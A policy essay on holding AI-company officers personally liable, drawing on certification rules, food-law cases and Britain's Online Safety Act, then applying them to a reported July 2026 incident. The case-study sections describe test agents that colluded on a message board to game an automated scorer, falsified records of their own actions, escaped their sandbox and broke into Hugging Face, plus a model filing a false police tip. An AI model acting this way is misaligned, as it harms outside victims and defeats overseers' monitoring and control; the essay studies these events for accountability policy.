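They must file either a certificate that the company materially complied with the department's cybersecurity rule in the previous calendar year or an acknowledgement that it did not. The acknowledgement must identify the requirements the company missed and give a timetable for meeting them. The company must keep the supporting evidence for five years.

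The acknowledgement is a useful addition because it lets a security chief who finds a gap in March report it without lying or leaving the form unsigned. The chief executive must sign it too. An acknowledgement may attract investigators, so some companies will probably interpret "materially" loosely to avoid filing one, but the department can check a certificate of compliance against the company's supporting records.

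The regulator has acted after breaches. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation paid $3 million in a settlement over failings that included certifying compliance when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. The rule sets no separate penalty for the individuals who sign, and they face far less personal risk than under section 906. Having to sign mainly leads senior people to ask questions before the April deadline.

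The department could build something similar for AI on filings it will already receive. According to Davis Polk, large developers must send it a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. The state can penalise a large developer for false statements about compliance with its own framework, but Davis Polk says the law provides no enforcement for false statements about catastrophic risk itself. A certificate would therefore be easier to enforce in New York if it tied claims about risk to specific promises in the framework.

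### A sample certificate for an AI model

This certificate is an illustration, and no law or company uses it. The developer would file it when releasing a model, and the regulator would have access to the full annexes.

> **ILLUSTRATION: Certificate of compliance with a safety framework**
>
> We, the chief executive and the safety officer, certify that for the model and version named above:
>
> 1. We have each read the safety framework in force on the release date and the complete risk assessment.
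> 2. The developer finished every test that the framework requires before release, using the version it released. Annex A lists the tests, dates and results.
> 3. The outside evaluators named in Annex B tested whether the model can help with biological weapons. We attach their full report.
> 4. The safeguards in Annex C were operating on the release date and performed as stated there.
> 5. To our knowledge, nobody has stolen the model's weights. Annex D describes the checks behind this statement.
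> 6. We have told the board in writing about every departure from the framework, and every staff objection to this release, that we know of.
> 7. In our judgment, the remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable. Annex E gives our reasons and the strongest evidence against them.
>
> Exceptions: [any statement we cannot make, the reason, and the date by which we will correct the problem]
>
> Signed: [chief executive] [safety officer]

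In **Statement 1**, the signer confirms having read the documents. An investigator can check who opened the files, but not who understood them. The statement is still useful because it prevents a signer from later saying that the report was someone else's responsibility. Paul McLinko of Wells Fargo admitted that he had not read all of a notice about 177 suspected bankers. If he had signed a statement like this, he would also have had to admit to making a false statement.

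**Statement 2, on the tests,** is the easiest to verify because logs record what the developer ran, when, and on which version. It would expose the developer in the earlier example that skipped a promised test. It would also have required Anthropic to list as exceptions the evaluations it finished three days late, which seems proportionate. Whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities is partly a matter of judgment, but the framework can reduce the room for judgment by specifying the methods and the minimum effort.

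**Statement 3** concerns the outside evaluators, whom a regulator can telephone. Attaching the full report also stops the signers from reporting "we expect to finish" as "finished". The evaluators' competence and independence remain matters of opinion, but the regulator can judge both from the report and the contract.

For Statement 4, on safeguards, inspectors can confirm that a filter was switched on and repeat the test of how many dangerous requests it blocked, but they cannot confirm that it is "effective" until someone defines the word. Annex C should therefore give a measured rate, such as the share of a fixed set of requests that got through, though no rate can guarantee how the filter will handle untried methods of attack.

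Statement 5, on the model weights, needs the words "to our knowledge", as parts of the section 302 certificate do, because nobody can prove that a theft has not occurred. The checks in Annex D can be verified. Without them, an officer could make the statement true by not looking for a theft.

**Statement 6** covers telling the board. Emails and board papers would show whether the directors received a warning. The statement is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley duty to tell the audit committee about certain frauds of any size. Both are meant to stop signers from deciding that a problem is too small to report to the directors. Signers are responsible only for what they know, so the heads of the testing teams should sign a similar statement about what they reported to their superiors.

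Measurement cannot settle **statement 7, on acceptable risk**. Two honest experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster is tolerable, or whether the chance is really that low. Executives also use judgment when they certify that accounts are fair, but they have detailed accounting standards and past practice to guide them, and AI safety has much less of either.

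A law can still penalise some misuse of the last statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. A stated opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold it, or if omitting facts about its basis makes it misleading. Under the same rule, the signers would be liable for deliberately leaving an alarming test result out of Annex E, but not for weighing a disclosed result differently from the regulator.

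A civil penalty for carelessness would suit statements 1 to 4, because the signers can check those facts before signing. Statements 5 and 6 depend on what the signers knew, so a regulator should have to prove that they knew the statements were false or had not made the checks they described. Signers who fill in the exceptions line truthfully should face no penalty for signing, even if the company is then held responsible for the missed test.

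## Officers convicted because of their position: food, drugs and online safety

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, a court can convict someone who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, whether or not they knew about it. A false-certification case, by contrast, depends on something the executive signed. Prosecutors seem to use the doctrine rarely, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers to three months in prison under it. Britain's Online Safety Act also exposes managers to prosecution because of their position, but mainly over what their company tells the regulator. No case against an individual under the Act's manager offences was publicly known by late 2026.

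### The president of a drug wholesaler

Joseph Dotterweich ran the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The court fined him $500 per count and gave him 60 days' probation.

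An appeals court overturned the conviction because it thought only the company could commit the offence, unless the company was a mere front for its president. The court relied on a clause that protects a seller who holds its supplier's signed guaranty that the goods are sound. The judges reasoned that only the business would normally obtain such a document, so Congress could not have meant an employee's guilt to depend on having one.

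The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a company can act only through people, and that a guaranty would protect everyone involved in a shipment. He accepted that the law could punish someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger." Somebody had to bear the risk of bad drugs, he reasoned, and Congress had placed it on the people who could at least find out what they were shipping rather than on customers, who could not.

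Frankfurter thought it "too treacherous" to define which employees stood in that relation, and he trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to be sensible. That gives little reassurance to someone deciding whether to take a job. In dissent, Justice Frank Murphy pointed out that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known about the shipments or taken part in them. He argued that guilt is personal, and that Congress should have to say unmistakably that it means to punish an officer who has done nothing wrong himself.

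### John Park's warehouses

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a clearer test in *Park*, based on whether the officer had the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found mouse and rat droppings throughout the Baltimore warehouse. They returned in March 1972 and found the building cleaner, but rodents had contaminated some of the food.

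Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the FDA wrote about Baltimore, he said, a vice president assured him that the local manager was dealing with the problem, and he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination he conceded that mostly the same people ran sanitation in both cities, and that his system "wasn't working perfectly".

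The justices thought the president could keep 16 warehouses free of rodents even if he could not watch 874 shops every day. They also thought the 1970 letter was fair evidence against him, because it showed he had reason to doubt his subordinates before the Baltimore inspection. By the same reasoning, an AI safety officer who learns that the testing team skipped a test on one model could have trouble claiming to have trusted that team with the next.

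Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law "does not require that which is objectively impossible". But Park had not asked the trial judge to put the defence of powerlessness to the jury, and the Court did not decide whether his testimony would have supported it. The leading case on powerlessness therefore gives little guidance on how much evidence an officer needs. A chief safety officer who had sent the board a written objection would have a stronger claim than one who had only complained informally to colleagues, but it is uncertain how much stronger.

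Justice Potter Stewart and two colleagues dissented, although they agreed with much of the majority's account of the law. Stewart read that account as a negligence rule and objected that the trial judge had not explained this to the jury. The judge had asked the jurors whether Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded he was guilty.

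### Salmonella at Quality Egg

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent until the autumn of 2010. Before July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and the result was negative. The DeCosters also hired consultants whose advice had helped them rid their Maine farms of salmonella, but they did not follow all of it in Iowa.

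The government estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill from contaminated eggs in 2010. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the company's laying areas, and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Its eggs were contaminated at about 39 times the national rate. The company claimed in its written safety plan that it tested its flocks to identify and control salmonella, but it had never done so. Employees had also falsified safety records, misled auditors and bribed an inspector.

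The flock tests are the closest parallel in these cases to an AI developer skipping a test it promised in its safety framework. Jack and Peter DeCoster each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that it had found no one at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated when they were sold. The judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and fined him $100,000. The food act limits the fine to $1,000, but a general federal sentencing law raises the limit to $100,000 for this class of offence.

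The DeCosters appealed against their prison terms, but the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the two men were negligent and "knew or should have known" about the risks and the need for more testing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Guilt without knowledge

The DeCosters' main constitutional argument was that sending them to prison violated due process, the guarantee that the government will not take away someone's liberty unfairly. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated and had not personally done anything wrong, so prison punished them for what their employees did. The dissenting judge, Arlen Beam, agreed. He cited *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for owning an unregistered automatic rifle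 because prosecutors should have had to prove he knew it could fire automatically. Beam also pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* describes a brief in which business groups similarly argued that the Supreme Court had allowed fines under the doctrine but had never approved prison without fault.

Murphy gave two main answers. First, she denied that the DeCosters were being punished for other people's conduct, because the food act punishes officers for their own failure to prevent or correct a violation. Second, she held that a crime protecting public health need not require knowledge if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress intended the rule. The three-month sentences met the first condition, and the convictions met the second because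 they were for misdemeanours rather than felonies.

Her first answer depends on the DeCosters having been careless. Judge Raymond Gruender, who supplied the second vote, explicitly read *Park* as requiring negligence and agreed with Beam that imprisoning someone purely for a subordinate's violation would raise serious constitutional problems. Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison sentence for responsible corporate actors upheld* goes further and reads all three judges as agreeing that such a sentence would violate due process. Murphy did not quite decide that, because she thought the food act did not impose this kind of liability.

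The proof of negligence is a weak point in the decision. The DeCosters had agreed that the sentencing judge could find facts on the balance of probabilities, so prosecutors did not have to prove negligence to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. If negligence is what makes prison acceptable, prosecutors should have to prove it at trial. A legislature writing a similar rule for AI officers could require this by making negligence part of the offence.

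I also think the phrase "guilt without knowledge" describes Dotterweich's case much better than the later two. Park had a letter about one dirty warehouse, and the DeCosters had years of positive tests. They did not know about the particular contaminated food, but they knew of a danger that a conscientious manager would have followed up.

Murphy's second answer limits how severe the penalties in such a law can be. Her court had earlier accepted a maximum of one year in prison for a crime that required no guilty knowledge. Another appeals court had ruled that a felony with a two-year maximum was too severe for such a crime. A bill that exposed AI officers to ten years in prison merely because of their position would therefore be open to legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act's ten-year maximum is easier to defend because it applies to people who wilfully defy an order.

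### How often prosecutors use it

No official body seems to publish a count of these convictions. In *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*, Marler, a food-safety lawyer with reason to follow such cases, describes *Park* as "seldom used", but that is only his impression. The FDA's policy is to name an individual whenever it recommends charging a company, but this does not show how often it recommends charges.

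Courts had sentenced corporate officers to prison before the DeCosters. The Eighth Circuit cites a company president who received three months for shipping adulterated eggs in 1943, and a Pennsylvania court that allowed a nine-month sentence for a corporate officer in 2011.

There is even less evidence on deterrence. Nobody appears to have compared hygiene or drug safety at companies whose officers feared prosecution with those whose officers did not. Acme's Baltimore warehouse was cleaner at the second inspection, but that inspection followed a warning letter and took place before Park was convicted. Inspections and letters may account for much of the improvement that lawyers credit to the doctrine. The DeCosters' barns had rodents even though their industry had had a criminal precedent about eggs for more than 60 years.

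A few cases could still have influenced other executives, because company lawyers mention sentences like three months in prison to their clients. But a legislator who wants to copy the doctrine for AI would be relying on a plausible argument about deterrence with very little data to support it.

### The manager named in the reply

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers social media, search engines, pornography sites and other online services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can send a company an information notice, a formal demand for facts or documents. Under section 103, Ofcom may require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. The company must choose someone it believes is a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to be able to ensure that it complies with the notice.

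A senior manager here is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the company organises its compliance with the act, or in running that work. This definition should stop a company from naming a junior employee as a scapegoat. The company must tell the manager that they have been named, and the notice must explain what could happen to them if the company does not comply.

Section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes the named manager guilty of a crime if the company committed one of four information offences and the manager "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The four offences are failing to comply with the notice, giving false information, sending encrypted information that Ofcom cannot understand, and destroying information.

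The test is similar to the reasonable-steps duty for British bankers, but failing it is a crime, and the word "all" makes it harder to pass for a manager who did only most of what was possible. Prosecutors have to prove the failure because it is part of the offence. A manager who checked the draft reply against the underlying records and corrected the errors should avoid conviction even if a colleague had hidden one file.

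Under the act, a manager charged over a failure to comply has a defence if they took the job too recently to prevent it. For the other three offences, it is a defence not to have been a senior manager at the time. A manager who never knew that the company had named them has a defence to all four.

The named manager faces only a fine for failing to comply with a notice. Section 113 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets a maximum of two years in prison for the other three offences, twice the basic maximum in American food law. In principle, a manager could therefore go to prison for a false answer that he or she sincerely believed but failed to check. The British law reduces the problem of convicting people who did not know of the wrongdoing, but does not remove it.

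### Parliament's fight over wider liability

According to the UK government's *Online Safety Bill*, an assessment of the draft law, ministers originally planned to have a deferred power to introduce the manager offences, in case companies did not cooperate with information requests. The government then put the offences in the bill itself.

In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative backbenchers supported an amendment to the bill under which managers could be jailed if their companies breached child-safety duties. The government could have lost the vote, so it promised to add its own version in the House of Lords, and the bill left the Commons without such a provision. That April, Fountain Court Chambers (2023) noted that the bill's offences for online companies were still limited to information, though this would probably change, and called the form of individual liability "highly unusual".

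Public debate suggested that managers would face wider liability than the bill provided for. Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal liability of senior managers and other individuals* (2023) contrasts the government's claim that managers would be personally liable for their companies' failures to comply with the bill itself, where most of the crimes were about information.

The final act was a compromise. If Ofcom finds that a company has broken certain duties to children, it can order the company to put things right. Defying that order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and company officers can also be guilty of it. The law firm RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that officers are at risk when the company commits an offence with their "consent, connivance or neglect". RPC's *5 Online Safety Act common misconceptions* rejects the idea that managers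 can be prosecuted for every breach of the act.

With the order, the officer knows exactly what to do before a crime is possible. Under the backbenchers' version, a court would have decided afterwards whether a manager had protected children well enough.

### No known charges

In early 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government how many companies it had prosecuted under the act. Lloyd's (2026) reply, *Online Safety Act 2023*, listed eight fines and investigations into 94 sites, but no prosecutions. By October there were 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a Lords committee, reports that only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. The letter does not mention a charge against any individual.

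In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not responding to an information notice, on top of £700,000 for having no age checks (Ofcom, 2026). A named manager could also be fined when a company fails to respond, but Ofcom announced only the company's penalty.

Companies may have named many managers without the public knowing, because the names go to Ofcom and the act does not require anyone to publish them. Ofcom's codes of practice separately ask each provider to name a senior person who answers to its top governing body for its duties on illegal content, reporting and complaints, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*. Failing in that role is not one of the information offences.

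The lack of charges is easy to explain without assuming that managers now behave well. Ofcom spent much of the first period writing its codes, and its chair told the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026) that it was only now about to concentrate on compliance. In addition, most of its early targets are small overseas services. Some have deliberately registered in places where they need to disclose little, so Ofcom may not know whom to prosecute. A British court could much more easily reach a manager at a large technology company with a London office.

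Ofcom found that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child-safety duties began, according to a witness session recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). This is discouraging for the act as a whole, but it does not show whether the manager offences work, because they are meant to get Ofcom honest answers.

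### Two ways to treat a skipped test

Under the American doctrine, an officer can be convicted over a prohibited condition, such as filth in a warehouse, even if nobody falls ill. The British offences punish withholding information from the regulator. The table applies both to an AI developer whose safety framework promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons. It assumes that a new law has made the test compulsory and that the safety officer had the power to stop the model's release.

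| What happens | Under a rule like *Park* | Under an offence like section 110 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skips the test and no regulator asks about it | The officer can be guilty | No offence |
| A regulator asks for the results and the developer does not answer | The officer can be guilty over the test, but not over the silence | A fine, if the officer did not take all reasonable steps to get an answer sent |
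| Staff invent results and the officer passes them on without checking | The officer can be guilty over the test | Up to two years in prison |
| The developer admits that it skipped the test | The officer can still be guilty | No offence |
| The developer completes the test and reports it honestly, but the model later helps an attacker | Guilty only if the law also bans releasing a dangerous model | No offence |

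The incentives differ most in the fourth row. Under a *Park* rule, an officer who discovers a missed test after release gives prosecutors a case by reporting it, whereas under the British rule the officer is protected by telling the truth. The result in the last row depends largely on what the law would mean by "dangerous".

### When people disagree about acceptable risk

The American doctrine is tolerable because nearly everyone agrees that things like mouse droppings don't belong in food. An officer can tell in advance what the law forbids, and an inspector can see whether it is there. With frontier AI, experts disagree about how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and about how well a laboratory test predicts what a model will do after release. If Congress made it a crime to hold a senior post at a company that released an "unreasonably dangerous" model, jurors would have to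 settle those disagreements after a disaster, when the danger would look obvious.

Even in the food industry, the rules on precautions were not settled when Quality Egg was shipping its eggs. Until July 2010, no federal rule required the company to test eggs after finding salmonella in its barns, but the court still counted its earlier failure to test against the DeCosters. The court's approach was reasonable after so many positive results, and shipping contaminated food had been illegal for decades anyway. For AI, the rules on which outcomes are banned and which precautions are required would both be new, and an officer might have to guess what each meant.

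A regulator can ask what a developer tested, when, and what the results were, and can judge whether the answer is true without deciding what level of risk is acceptable. If someone had demanded Quality Egg's flock-test results in 2009, the company would have had to admit it had none or lie, which could have made a named manager liable. Either response might have brought inspectors to the barns before 56,000 people fell ill.

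Ofcom suggested that it might use these notices to require companies to generate information they did not already have. Meta objected that a company could then face criminal liability for failing to produce something it had already said it could not produce. An AI regulator might similarly demand a reliable estimate of the chance that a model will deceive its users, though perhaps nobody knows how to calculate one. If the officer replies that no such estimate exists and explains why, the law should treat that as a complete answer.

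The larger weakness of the British design is that a company can be reckless as long as it is frank with the regulator. A developer could report that its model gives useful help with a weapon and release it anyway, and its named manager would be safe from prosecution. Someone therefore needs the power to stop the release, as the Secretary of Commerce would have under the FRONTIER Act, and officers who ignore the order should be liable. Some reformers favour a corporate offence of failing to prevent AI harm, which would put more of the risk on the company.

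For now, the information offence suits frontier AI better. Prison should be reserved for people who knew that an answer was false or deliberately avoided finding out, while a manager who was merely careless in checking a reply should pay a fine. The *Park* approach could be added later for a few duties as clear as keeping rodents out of a warehouse, such as completing a compulsory test before release or storing model weights on approved systems. The maximum penalty should stay low, and the officer should need real authority over the task.

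The information offence also works only if the regulator knows what to ask. Ofcom could ask a platform about its moderators or age checks knowing roughly what a normal answer looks like. An official who has never seen an AI evaluation may accept a true but useless reply, and the manager who approved it will have committed no crime.

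## A test case: the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in late May and again in late June, but testing continued. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack two days after an alert led it to investigate. Personal liability for a named safety officer would probably have been most useful earlier, when OpenAI decided to restart the tests on July 7.

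### What OpenAI knew and when

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask a model to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's public summary, says that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and set up a message board.

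OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer would grade them. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

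| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal software service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the service |
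| July 7 | Began new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI approved the restart |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| July 19–21 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests, make the connection, tell Hugging Face and go public |

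The gap between June 27 and July 7 is troubling. The responders in June knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its importance. Neither report identifies who advised against stopping the run or who approved the restart.

OpenAI also had software that could read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs but not on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

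IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, emphasizes OpenAI's response, and the company largely agrees. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how staff passed on early warnings and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

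The outside researchers could not settle who was at fault. Their agreement with OpenAI covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the quality of the safeguards and of the company's response. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, is still an open question.

Government investigators may find out more. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called its continued testing reckless. California's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Alabama's subpoena is addressed to the company, but the headline of its attorney general's press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into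 OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), also names the chief executive. None of these investigations has yet established that an individual did anything wrong.

### Did any law require a report?

The intrusion probably did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the event with that definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it applies only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the incident shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. New York's law was also not yet in force.

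Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording of California's law better than the simpler view in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which is that the law excludes this kind of evaluation altogether. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on assigned targets, not to produce an attack on a real company.

At a hearing on August 10, a California emergency services official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before the two detailed reports came out on August 26. Wijk and colleagues then revealed that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained some falsified entries. This strengthens the case that the agents used deception. However, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a court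 would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. A wider definition would not necessarily have produced an earlier report, because California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. If the 15 days had started with the alert on July 19, the deadline would have been August 3, well after OpenAI went public. If they had started on June 27, the deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the attack.

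The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, would shorten the reporting period to 72 hours, and three of its four reporting triggers apply even if no harm has occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. If the events of June 27 had met one of those three triggers, the government would have been told by June 30, a week before the restart.

### Analysis: an imaginary officer on the same dates

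Suppose a developer with the same history had a safety officer who was accountable for internal testing, could stop any test and personally approved the July 7 restart. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, and applying the precedents to this fictional officer does not accuse any real person. Most of the rules below would need new legislation before they could apply to an AI developer.

**False statement.** To bring a fraud case, prosecutors or the SEC would first need a specific untrue or misleading statement. Even very careless testing would not be enough without one. Suppose the developer's website said that models under test could not reach the internet, and the officer kept sending the page to investors after hearing what the internal team saw in May. That would closely resemble the claim that survived against Timothy Brown of SolarWinds. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches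 Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as "IPO-bound", so investors would be easy to find.

The officer's best defence would be ignorance. The team that saw the problem in May might never have told the officer, or the officer might have believed that rebuilding the service had solved it. The prosecution would need emails or witnesses to show otherwise.

I doubt this route would have brought earlier disclosure. The officer could have avoided liability by quietly deleting the sentence from the website, and Hugging Face would have learned nothing from the deletion. An officer worried about proof of knowledge might even have preferred not to ask the May team for details.

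**Reasonable steps.** A British-style regulator would begin by showing that the developer broke a requirement, so a legislature would first have to write one, such as a duty to keep models under test away from other people's systems. The regulator would then ask whether, before approving the restart, the officer had seen the June 27 advice, asked other teams about similar behaviour and checked that someone would monitor the new runs.

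The defence would have substance. By July 6 the responders had rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and warned the supplier about the flaw they had found. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Specialists had also advised in June that the run could continue. John Pottage of UBS won his case with a similar defence.

The regulator's best answer would be the lack of monitoring after the restart. Even without predicting the second flaw, an officer could have seen that agents which had just taken over an internal service needed closer monitoring, and the developer already had a tool for it. A restart based only on an assurance that the service was fixed would resemble Carlos Abarca's reliance on the supplier's letter at TSB. If the officer knew about the message board, restarting without monitoring would be very hard to defend. Otherwise,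 the regulator would have to prove that a competent officer would have found out about it in the two days between the July 5 incident and the restart.

This route offers the best chance of earlier disclosure, especially if the law also required openness with the regulator. The officer would have had a reason to report the July 5 takeover instead of treating it as an internal repair. This route might also have prevented the intrusion, because an officer who expected questions about the restart would have been more likely to insist on monitoring. But an officer who only wanted to avoid blame could have collected a signed memo from the on-call staff and restarted the tests anyway.

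**Certification.** A certificate that a developer files when it releases a model would not have covered this case, because OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved. To cover such cases, the officer would have to sign a certificate every quarter, or before any test with safeguards turned off.

Suppose the officer signed a statement on June 30 that, to their knowledge, no model had reached the internet without permission. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley criminal rule, prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew about the May incidents, so an officer who had not heard of them would have a complete defence. A second statement, that the developer had a working system for reporting such incidents to the officer, would be harder to defend because the company had already had the news for a month.

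The June 30 certificate could have revealed the problem three weeks before OpenAI's announcement if the May team had been required to sign for what it had seen. But companies usually take several weeks to file quarterly accounts, and a similar delay would have pushed the certificate into late July or August. A signature just before the restart would have been more useful.

**Liability by position.** A law could forbid a developer to let its models enter other people's computers without permission. Under a rule like *Park*, prosecutors would need to prove the intrusion and the officer's power to prevent it, but not that the officer knew about it. Hugging Face's records would prove most of what they need to show about the intrusion.

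The officer could claim that nobody could have guarded against an unknown flaw. Prosecutors would reply that the officer could have left the tests off. A better defence would be that the chief executive had ordered the restart, or that the company had never settled who could refuse a restart. OpenAI's promise to "clarify decision rights" suggests that this authority could be unclear at a real developer.

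This rule might well have delayed disclosure. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found credentials that matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. An officer who was already guilty because of the intrusion would have had a strong reason to call a lawyer before calling Hugging Face. The delay would probably have been short in this case, since Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but another victim might not have had such a clue.

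None of the four rules could have made the developer disclose the intrusion between July 11 and July 19, because its staff did not know about it. Hugging Face had to detect and stop the attack by itself. A penalty for silence would have helped in those eight days only if it had led the officer to set up better monitoring beforehand.

### Two longer delays

OpenAI's disclosure to Hugging Face was quick compared with two other cases. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had broken into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

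A named officer's liability would depend almost entirely on when the developer discovered that breach. If staff found it in September and reported it promptly, the problem was poor monitoring, and only the reasonable-steps route to liability would apply. If they found it in June and waited, a duty to be open with the regulator could make the officer who withheld the news liable. That duty would need to cover foreign victims, since an American state office might not pass a report on to the Australian government.

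In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

A false tip that ends up in a spam folder is far too minor for the catastrophic-risk laws, and prosecuting a senior officer over it would be absurd. Requiring the developer to tell affected outsiders within a few days, backed by a modest fine on the company, would be enough. Anthropic's safety officer faces no personal penalty, so the case provides little evidence about liability, but it suggests that having even a powerful officer is not enough to ensure fast detection.

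Other developers also had trouble noticing intrusions. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. An officer who feared punishment for past intrusions might have been slower to order such a review. A law could avoid this by protecting officers who report what they find in an honest search.

### Can one person answer for what an agent does?

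Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no one seems to have predicted it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses this as a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. The law cannot punish software, which has no guilty mind, and it is hard to hold developers or users liable for behaviour they could not foresee or control. Krook also describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad result that no individual is clearly responsible.

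The July attack included many instances of both. One agent decided it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's training may also have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. Treating the agents' choices as the officer's own would make little sense.

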